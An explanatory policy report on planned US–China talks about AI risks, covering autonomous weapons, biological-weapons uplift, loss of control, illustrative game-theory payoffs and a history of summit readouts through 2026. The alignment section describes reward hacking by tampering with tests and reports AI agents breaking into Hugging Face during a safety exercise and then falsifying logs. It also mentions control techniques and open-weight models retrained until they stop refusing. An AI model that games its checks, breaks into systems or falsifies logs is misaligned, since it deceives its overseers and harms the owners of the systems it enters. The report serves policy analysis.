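# Autonomous weapons, AI-enabled bioweapons and value alignment in US–China–EU talks on AI

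## What are the three agenda items, and who would discuss them?

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in 2026 their governments began to plan regular talks about the technology's dangers. US officials and the American press have named three subjects for those talks. The first is weapons that choose their own targets, which could kill people no commander decided to attack. The second is AI models that could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon it would otherwise lack the skill to make. The third is AI systems that could start doing something their makers never wanted and cannot stop. Scientists and think tanks have urged governments to discuss the same subjects, and some would include the European Union (EU). *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva,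 lists all three among the extreme risks that rivals share an interest in containing.

The list comes more from the American side than the Chinese. In May 2026, shortly before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported plans for regular meetings on unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by "non-state actors" using open-source tools, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The Wire China cautioned that neither government had confirmed that agenda, and the newsletter aisafetychina noted that the Chinese announcement of a dialogue gave no detail of its scope. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that in September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, spoke of uncontrollable AI agents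 and of non-state actors with cyber or biological weapons. His reported remarks that day did not mention autonomous weapons.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once switched on, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, gives roughly this as the common description. Governments have not agreed on a definition and still argue over whether it should include the word "lethal".

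The Harpy, an Israeli-made drone with a warhead in its body, is an old and fairly simple example of an autonomous weapon. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles there, searches for radar signals it can recognise, and dives onto the antenna sending them. The operators do not choose the antenna or approve the dive.

A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper is larger than the Harpy and carries more weapons. It flies on autopilot much of the time, but a crew at a distant base watches the video, picks the target and fires. Unlike the Harpy, the Reaper cannot attack if its radio link fails.

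Automatic missile defence is harder to classify. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry. In its automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, because a crew would have only seconds to react. The description of LAWS, read literally, also covers the Phalanx, yet navies have relied on it for decades without much protest. It differs from the Harpy in how much its operators know beforehand. The Phalanx stays on its ship and shoots at fast objects heading toward it, and sailors standing by can turn it off. The Harpy's operators do not know which radar it will strike, when it will strike, or who will be near the radar.

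AI greatly widens the range of things a weapon can recognise. A drone with a camera and trained image-recognition software can look for trucks, or for people. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) lists autonomous manoeuvre and target acquisition among AI's military advantages and points to the use of AI tools in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Human control, meaning people's ability to understand, direct and stop a system, matters more as the range of targets widens. States disagree about how much human control the use of force requires.

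### Biological weapons and "uplift"

An AI-enabled biological weapon is a disease agent or toxin that is meant to harm and that AI has made easier to design, obtain or use. The AI is not part of the weapon, and the same bacteria are equally dangerous whether their maker learned the method at a university, in a library or from a chatbot. The question for governments is therefore how much the chatbot helped.

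Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning how much better a person does a dangerous task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people without laboratory training attempt one step in growing a virus using only the web, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also get an AI model, and 25 succeed. The model's uplift on that step is 15 percentage points. If only 10 of the second group succeed, the uplift is zero, even if the model's answers look alarming. The same model can give a novice a lot of uplift and a trained virologist almost none, so a claim about uplift means little unless we know what the users could already do.

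Officials are concerned here with non-state actors, meaning people or groups, such as terrorist organisations, that act for no government. Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, describe both countries as potential targets of such actors, who might use AI to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Beijing seems to share this concern. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

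The reference to "open-source tools" in the May agenda points to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and cut them off. With an open-weight model, a user can run it in private and retrain it until it no longer refuses. Some models refuse less reliably even before any retraining. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite a risk evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

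### Alignment in two senses

Engineers and diplomats both speak of value alignment, and they can mean different things by it.

For engineers, value alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing out its goals. If they reward a programming model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Both earn the reward, so the developers cannot tell from the score alone which one the model has learned.

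AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using other software. The worry stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They then falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters. The article adds that Australia had blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal.

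Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A break-in by AI agents does not qualify if their operators can still shut them down. MacCarthy and Schonander distinguish two kinds of countermeasure. Alignment techniques make agents do what people want. Control techniques keep agents inside safe environments and make outside systems harder to attack, so that an agent with the wrong goal does less damage. A developer who doubts that alignment techniques work will rely more on control techniques.

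Alignment also raises a diplomatic question about whose values a system should follow. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". An American executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Lonergan notes that Beijing considers AI's security risks to the regime and the party as well as to international security. A chatbot that does exactly what its American developer intended could therefore count as unsafe in China. The two governments are unlikely to resolve this disagreement over values, but they can still discuss Bessent's uncontrollable agents, since an agent that falsifies logs is a problem for its owner whatever the owner's values.

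### Who causes the harm

The three dangers have little in common besides AI. With autonomous weapons, a government uses its own weapon; with AI-enabled bioweapons, an outsider misuses someone else's model; and when value alignment fails, an AI system acts against everyone's wishes.

| Subject | Who causes the harm | What the AI system does | Existing treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A state, using its own weapon | Attacks targets that its commanders did not pick one by one | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons |
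| AI-enabled biological weapons | An outsider who misuses a model | Gives its user the help requested | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Loss of control | The system itself | Pursues something that nobody intended | No dedicated treaty |

Better alignment, in the sense of obedience to the user, would not solve the problem in the middle row, where a model faithfully does what a terrorist asks. The remedy there is a model that puts its developer's prohibitions above its user's wishes. The promises governments might exchange also differ. On weapons, a state would restrain its own armed forces. On biological misuse, it would police companies and people on its territory. On loss of control, it would have to require something of its developers that they do not yet know how to guarantee.

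Some real cases will fit more than one row. A state could use AI in a secret biological weapons programme, and a militia could buy autonomous drones. Bruun and colleagues report that when governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in New York in May 2025, they worried, among other concerns, about the weapons spreading to non-state actors. An autonomous weapon can also malfunction and attack an unintended target, which moves it towards the bottom row. Cyberattack, the danger that most alarmed Washington in 2026, belongs in two rows, because criminals can use a model to break into a hospital's network and an AI agent can break in without being told to. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, drew much the same distinction when she told VOA that incidents divide into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using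 AI.

The party that causes harm may also not be the one responsible for it. Asked about Hugging Face, Bessent said "that is the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", in an interview reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. On that view, a company would still be responsible for harm in the bottom row, even though nobody in the company wanted it.

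### Three unequal powers

The United States and China lead in frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries also have large, nuclear-armed militaries.

The EU's 27 member states form one of the world's largest markets, and its AI Act binds companies that sell AI there, wherever they have their headquarters. But unlike the US and China, the EU does not command armies. Member states such as France and Poland decide what weapons their forces use, and the EU cannot make promises about those weapons on their behalf.

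### Official and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks are between scholars or former officials, who then inform their governments. Because only officials can commit a state to anything, they arrive with instructions and tend to guard their words, while scholars are freer to float an idea or go into technical detail.

The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Switzerland in May 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concern about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, which limit the American technology China can buy. The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for two years.

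The Brookings Institution and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial meetings of experts on AI and national security since 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander credit those meetings with helping to prepare the official talks of 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a participant for seven years, discusses the two sides' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. Unofficial meetings can also address questions that official delegations have barely discussed. *Topics for Track IIs*, a list of suggestions from the think tank IAPS, includes ways to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems and tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight. Among safety methods, it favours those that would do little to strengthen the other side's models.

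The official channel reopened in September 2026 as the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for all AI, whatever its capability. Alongside the dialogue, the two governments agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures, which are modest, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival. She does not count them as arms control because they limit nothing and come with no verification, which is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

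That dialogue is bilateral, so the EU has no seat in it. Its member states meet the United States and China in older forums with more members. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons and decides by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on LAWS in Geneva since 2017. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons and has no inspection system. The United States and China are parties to both treaties. The EU is a party to neither, so European governments speak there in their own names. A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the GGE's meetings in 2024 and 2025, and Austria has led the sponsors of the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons.

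## Why would rival governments agree to talk about these three dangers?

Governments that distrust each other can still reach an agreement if each expects to be better off with it than without it. Whether they keep it depends on what each could gain by breaking it, and that gain differs sharply among the three dangers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these differences easier to see.

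The scores in this table are invented for illustration. A higher score means an outcome the government prefers. In each pair, the first score is for the United States and the second is for China.

| What the governments do | Promise to limit autonomous weapons | Promise to safeguard AI models against bioweapons misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the United States keeps it | 0, 4 | 1, 2 |
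| Only China keeps it | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Neither keeps it | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

### Autonomous weapons and the temptation to arm

If both governments limit their autonomous weapons, neither gains an edge, both save money, and fewer weapons could start a fight by accident, so each scores 3. If both arm, neither gains an edge, but both have spent more and are in more danger, so each scores 1. If only one arms, it gains a military lead and scores 4, while the other scores 0.

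The United States does better by arming, whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by arming and 3 by holding back too. If China arms, those scores fall to 1 and 0. China faces the same choice, so both countries arm and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one about lethal autonomous weapons with the same structure. In that scenario, the worst outcome for a state is to accept limits while its rival quietly builds drone swarms that outmatch its piloted aircraft.

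Talking does not change these scores, but a good chance of catching a violation does. Suppose one side arms and is found out after a year, and the other side then arms too. The violator scores 4 in the first year and 1 in the second, a total of 5, while two years of mutual restraint would give it 6. A promise about autonomous weapons is therefore of little use unless each side can detect a breach fairly quickly.

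The dilemma also disappears for any weapon that a government would not want even if no other country had it. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the two leaders negotiated only when and where to announce it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a ban on all military uses of AI is unlikely, because civilian engineers develop most AI and people use it everywhere, but that states might still prohibit particular uses.

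### Biological weapons and the need for reassurance

A terrorist who wants a chatbot's help needs only one model that will give it. If American companies build strong safeguards and Chinese companies do not, the terrorist uses a Chinese model. The United States has then paid for testing and filters but is hardly safer, so it scores 1. China has spent nothing and is as exposed as before, so it scores 2. Both countries get the protection, worth 4, only if both safeguard their models. Kyle Chan calls the terrorist's tactic "safety arbitrage," which means looking in both countries for the least restrictive system. He describes it in *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of the essays that participants in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua meetings wrote together.

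Neither government gains by cheating here. If China safeguards its models, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same and 2 by not doing so. It would go without safeguards only if it expected China to do so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if either doubts the other. *GT-HarmBench* uses the stag hunt to model the adoption of safe practices in general.

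The trust required is modest. Let p be the chance, in Washington's estimate, that China will keep its promise. Safeguarding is worth 4 to Washington if China keeps its promise and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Not safeguarding is worth 2 whatever China does, so safeguarding is the better choice once p exceeds one third. Officials can raise p by showing each other how they test models and what they have required of their companies, so ordinary dialogue does more good here than on weapons. There is some sign that Chinese experts see the matter this way. Tsinghua CISS, the security centre that runs the meetings with Brookings, published a text in 2026 warning that individuals could gain biological capabilities once confined to advanced state laboratories. The text adds that neither China nor the United States would benefit.

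Chinese companies release almost all their models for anyone to download, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, in order to embed them in technology at home and abroad. If real safeguards meant giving that up, Beijing's score for mutual safeguarding might fall from 4 to below 2, and Beijing would refuse them even if it trusted Washington completely. A terrorist might also get a capable model from a third country, so Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings essays, argues that cooperation between the two powers is necessary but far from sufficient.

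### Uncontrolled AI and the size of the risk

In this third example, racing means developing more capable AI as fast as possible and accepting weaker precautions. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a country gains 3 by racing and loses 20 if it loses control of the resulting AI. Its leader should race only if the gain of 3 is greater than 20 multiplied by the extra chance of disaster that racing brings. Racing is worthwhile if it adds 10 percentage points of risk, for an expected loss of 2, but a mistake if it adds 20 points, for an expected loss of 4. The gain and the expected loss are equal at 15 points.

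Nobody can measure the added risk, so the decision depends on how large leaders believe it is. Two governments could agree on the 3 and the 20 and still choose opposite policies because one thinks the added risk is 5 points and the other thinks 25. A frightening incident or a convincing test result could therefore change a government's policy without any concession from its rival. That gives officials a reason to compare evidence even if they don't intend to sign anything.

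Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out a fuller version in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states must each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe (the match with the break-even point above is a coincidence), and they vary how bad leaders think the catastrophe would be. When leaders rate the harm as low, both states race, and the temptation is strongest when they are nearly level. When leaders rate it as very high, both pause without needing a deal.

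The cases in between are of most interest to diplomats. In some, both states want to pause together, but each fears pausing alone, as in the stag hunt. In others, the leading state pauses and the one behind takes the gamble because it sees no other chance to overtake. In the model, pausing becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage or if the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

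Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligence race is one of these problems of trust, starting from the assumptions of people who want to race. Those people say that the first country to own a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, great enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If so, rivals might attack the data centres before the system was finished. A system that powerful would also threaten the country that built it if its developers lost control. Informed governments that care most about survival would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected the other side to. The argument does not apply to leaders who do not believe in the decisive advantage, though they also have less reason to race.

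Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. We can infer little from these figures about what Trump or Xi believes, and Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a pause at present. It is also unclear whether both governments think they are racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars, though a company's plan is weak evidence of its government's plans.

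### Proposals for talks

Proposals for US–China talks are older than the dialogue that began in 2026. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued for talks in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, citing a Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union each guarded their own nuclear weapons against theft, but each would also be in danger if terrorists or rogue officers got hold of one of the other's weapons. According to Kissinger and Allison (2023), the two enemies therefore found it in their interest to discuss the problem and to describe to each other the practices and technologies they used to prevent it. The incentives were similar to those in the bioweapons example, since each country was safer when its rival's weapons were better secured.

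Kissinger and Allison thought only part of nuclear diplomacy would carry over to AI, because companies rather than governments are developing it, inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles, and the technology advances too fast for negotiations that last decades. They also expected calls for a pause or a world authority to fail, as similar nuclear proposals had, because no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. As a smaller step, they proposed that Biden and Xi meet privately and each explain how he judged the risks, how his country was preventing catastrophic uses, and what it was doing to stop its companies exporting dangers. A joint advisory group of scientists would prepare the next round of talks.

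The United States and China can talk more easily about AI dangers that both fear. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements about the most extreme risks by officials and leading experts in both countries. They found several shared worries, including AI that escapes human control and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese standards committee told providers to be cautious with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, they showed that serious people in both countries hold these views, but not how many do.

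For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. Researchers who read both languages went through them line by line, sorted 430 passages by type of risk and type of remedy, and graded how far the two countries agreed on each. They found the strongest agreement on making AI systems reliable and ensuring that users know what they are dealing with.

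The United States and China agreed only moderately on dangerous capabilities, which include biological weapons and escape from human control. Their documents overlapped fairly strongly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the two sides understood the problem differently. American documents focused on how much AI adds to what a person could find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, and a later draft of a Chinese standard dropped its mention of chemical and biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about AI copying itself and evading oversight, and much more in the United States.

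They recommended that officials discuss how to test models for such abilities and how to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, and that standards bodies handle ordinary product safety. Their evidence is dated because the American side of the comparison relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has revoked. Their risk categories also leave out autonomous weapons, so the comparison can support talks on at most two of the three dangers.

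Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, started from the military side. Writing for Sandia, one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories, they offered the new Trump administration a menu of four options:

- an official dialogue with China on military uses of AI;
- a summit between the two leaders with AI high on the agenda;
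- unofficial and semi-official talks with more engineers and industry experts in the room;
- work with Britain and Japan if cooperation with China proved impossible.

They favoured military subjects partly because Trump wanted to free American companies from regulation, and a deal about armed forces would not burden those companies.

Zheng reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in the Brookings essays, arguing that misuse by non-state actors is easier to discuss than military affairs. Keeping dangerous capabilities from third parties, in Zheng's view, doesn't require either country to restrain its own development. The three examples above support Zheng's ordering. Military subjects are easy to discuss only when neither side was tempted in the first place, as with letting AI make nuclear launch decisions.

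Chan's practical suggestions follow from the same common interest. The two countries could agree on what models must refuse to do in cyber, chemical and biological matters. They could tell each other about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their requests. An emergency line would help if a terrorist group made an attack on one country look like the work of the other. Michael O'Hanlon, an American participant, supports these ideas but doubts that they are enough. Laboratories and computers are hard to monitor from outside, and he expects real results only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another. He ends his essay by urging China and Taiwan to find a settlement that both can accept, which is a lot to expect from talks about AI.

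### The objection that agreement is premature

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, is less interested in what governments ought to want than in what they do want.

In a September 2025 article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Lewis wrote that an agreement on AI would require a small number of participants, a shared perception of the threat, and agreement that they need to do something about it. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 met the last two conditions for nuclear weapons. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War, came close to nuclear war, and spent the following decades negotiating.

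Lewis saw nothing comparable in 2025. Russia's thinking was unclear. China had expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seemed to believe it could manage the risk without pausing development, and both countries appeared unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with Washington. Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to hold America back, and recalls that in conventional arms talks Beijing proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. NIPP (2026), an American policy institute, argued more bluntly in July 2026 that China is behind in the most important models and chips and so gains by slowing everyone else down.

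On biological weapons, Lewis considers two possible agreements. Leaders could promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, but this would require the presidents' interest, and Lewis thought they were preoccupied with other things. Governments could instead set technical thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control arrangement, does for missile range and payload, but nobody understands AI well enough yet to write thresholds that would last. Lewis calls demands for an international agreement "premature" and would rather amend existing non-proliferation agreements.

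A year later, in September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to a formal dialogue, so Lewis's observation that China was unwilling to talk no longer holds. The change was visible by the May summit, and in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report of the planned meeting. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, then negotiated for 12 hours in New York, according to Qazinform, which suggests that neither government was avoiding the subject.

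Lewis's condition of a shared threat holds up better. Bessent said after the session that the two sides wanted to discuss protocols so that they "can agree on what the leading AI dangers are" (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). The talks were thus supposed to produce agreement about the danger. It was likewise unclear which incidents would justify using the planned reporting line or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

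The will to accept limits was also weak, though Lewis had looked for the reluctance elsewhere. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported from the White House summit that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. In November Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments have become more willing to talk since Lewis's article, but its main claim was about binding agreements, and nothing they did that autumn contradicts it.

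### One negotiation or several

Governments could put all three subjects into a single package, and the best reason to do so is that each side would have more to lose by cheating. In the table, a government that keeps both promises scores 3 on weapons and 4 on safeguards, for a total of 7. If it arms in secret, and its rival finds out and abandons the safeguards in reply, it scores 4 on weapons and 2 on safeguards, for a total of 6, so it no longer gains by arming. But a cheat might reasonably doubt that its rival would carry out this threat, because doing so would expose the rival's own people to terrorists.

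The subjects also overlap. Chan lists cheap autonomous drones among the tools non-state actors might use, and Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the same essays, thinks AI is most dangerous where several risks combine, such as biological design tools and poor laboratory oversight. Some American analysts want a broad agenda for reasons like these. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, theft of models and use by third parties. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, hopes for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's, but would keep export controls out of the talks.

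MacCarthy and Schonander think all this is too ambitious. They want regular exchanges between technical experts about a short list of risks, without trading concessions. Each government would adopt the precautions it found sensible and tell the other about them, without waiting for the other to act. They call this "parallel", a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. Their list includes biological weapons and unreliable AI but not autonomous weapons. They blame the failure of the 2024 talks partly on mismatched delegations, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. A package would make such a mismatch harder to avoid, because it would need generals, disease specialists and AI engineers in the same talks.

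Qi also prefers to start with small projects that build working relationships before anyone attempts a comprehensive agreement. Camp and Bachman expect more progress from specific issues than from a sweeping deal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and that governments should start with confidence-building measures.

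In the illustrative scores, each government gets 4 plus 1, or 5, if they settle only the safeguards and go on arming. If they insist on a package, each gets 7 if it succeeds and 3 if it fails. The package therefore has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above one half. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing binding limits, so even odds look optimistic and separate talks seem wiser.

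Washington and Beijing have so far kept the subjects partly separate. Bessent's September agenda for officials covered uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, while Trump and Xi took up military AI themselves. In November the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

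## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Bessent described the November agreement in a television interview, and neither government has published a text that contains it. After a summit, each government normally issues its own summary, called a readout. If nearly the same sentence appears in both readouts, officials from the two sides probably negotiated it. A sentence in only one may be something one leader said without the other agreeing to it. Few sentences about AI have appeared in both since 2023, and none limits what either country may build.

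### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi first took up the subject on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. According to the American readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. Beijing's readout listed a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. Days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads, but neither readout contained such a pledge.

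The US–China dialogue on AI met once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and produced no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its side had complained about American restrictions. The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations, where that year China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Both were General Assembly resolutions, which are not binding.

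The most specific commitment came when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' readouts, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That commitment covers only this decision and does not mention AI. In a separate sentence on military AI, they called only for the two countries to consider the risks carefully and develop the technology in a prudent and responsible manner.

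The Lima agreement allows a president to rely almost entirely on software when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. If software read radar data, concluded that missiles were on their way and recommended a launch, a president with a few minutes to accept or reject the advice would still be making the decision. American policy is stricter. Since 2022 it has required a person "in the loop" for the steps critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, as well as for the decision itself. Britain and France had also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. China had made no such public promise before Lima, so the main gain there was Xi's endorsement of the principle.

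The Lima sentence is a political statement, not a treaty, so neither government would break any law by abandoning it. It also sets up no checks on compliance.

### Beijing, May 2026

The AI talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, Xi mentioned AI as one of several possible fields for cooperation, but they announced no agreement on it.

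Trump then went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gave the general aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since. Beijing confirmed after the visit that the two countries would open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not say what it would cover. This was in substance the same commitment to talk that Biden and Xi had made in November 2023.

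### Washington, September 2026

The first conversation took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that it was part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

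Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the two teams, agreed in New York to set up a channel for major AI incidents, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. The presidents endorsed it within the week. Both negotiators are senior economic officials, so the delegations were not mismatched as they were in 2024, but neither commands soldiers or oversees biological laboratories.

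Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passage from the White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

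| Point | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
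| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of any agreement on the term |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two texts are almost identical, which suggests that officials settled the wording together. The agreement is modest, since a promise to exchange views does not commit either government to change its conduct. The passages on AI do not mention weapons, biology, safeguards for models or who would answer the incident line.

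The disagreement over whether to say "superintelligence" (SI) or "AI" is probably harmless, because both governments appear to treat the terms as synonyms. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects" the phrase used by the American side, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The ministry continued to write "AI" in its own documents. A binding agreement would have to state that the terms are synonyms, because many engineers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, and a signatory could later argue that a promise about SI did not apply to ordinary models.

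Two other Chinese statements go a little further than the shared text. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", a phrase missing from the ministry's own eight points. The ministry also announced that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could naturally include rules for encounters between autonomous drones at sea, but the announcement does not mention AI.

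### "Brakes" and "human control"

Trump wrote before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. In Washington, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports both statements.

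The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that China wanted to stop American progress, that the United States was ahead by a year or more, and that he saw no reason to open up the technology to a country that was behind.

Trump was talking about the speed of AI development and Xi about human control. Their statements did not directly conflict, because a government can refuse to slow down while insisting that people stay in charge. Xi did not offer to slow China's own development either. The two would disagree only if keeping control required going more slowly. "Human control" is also easy to endorse because nobody has defined a test for it that a government could fail.

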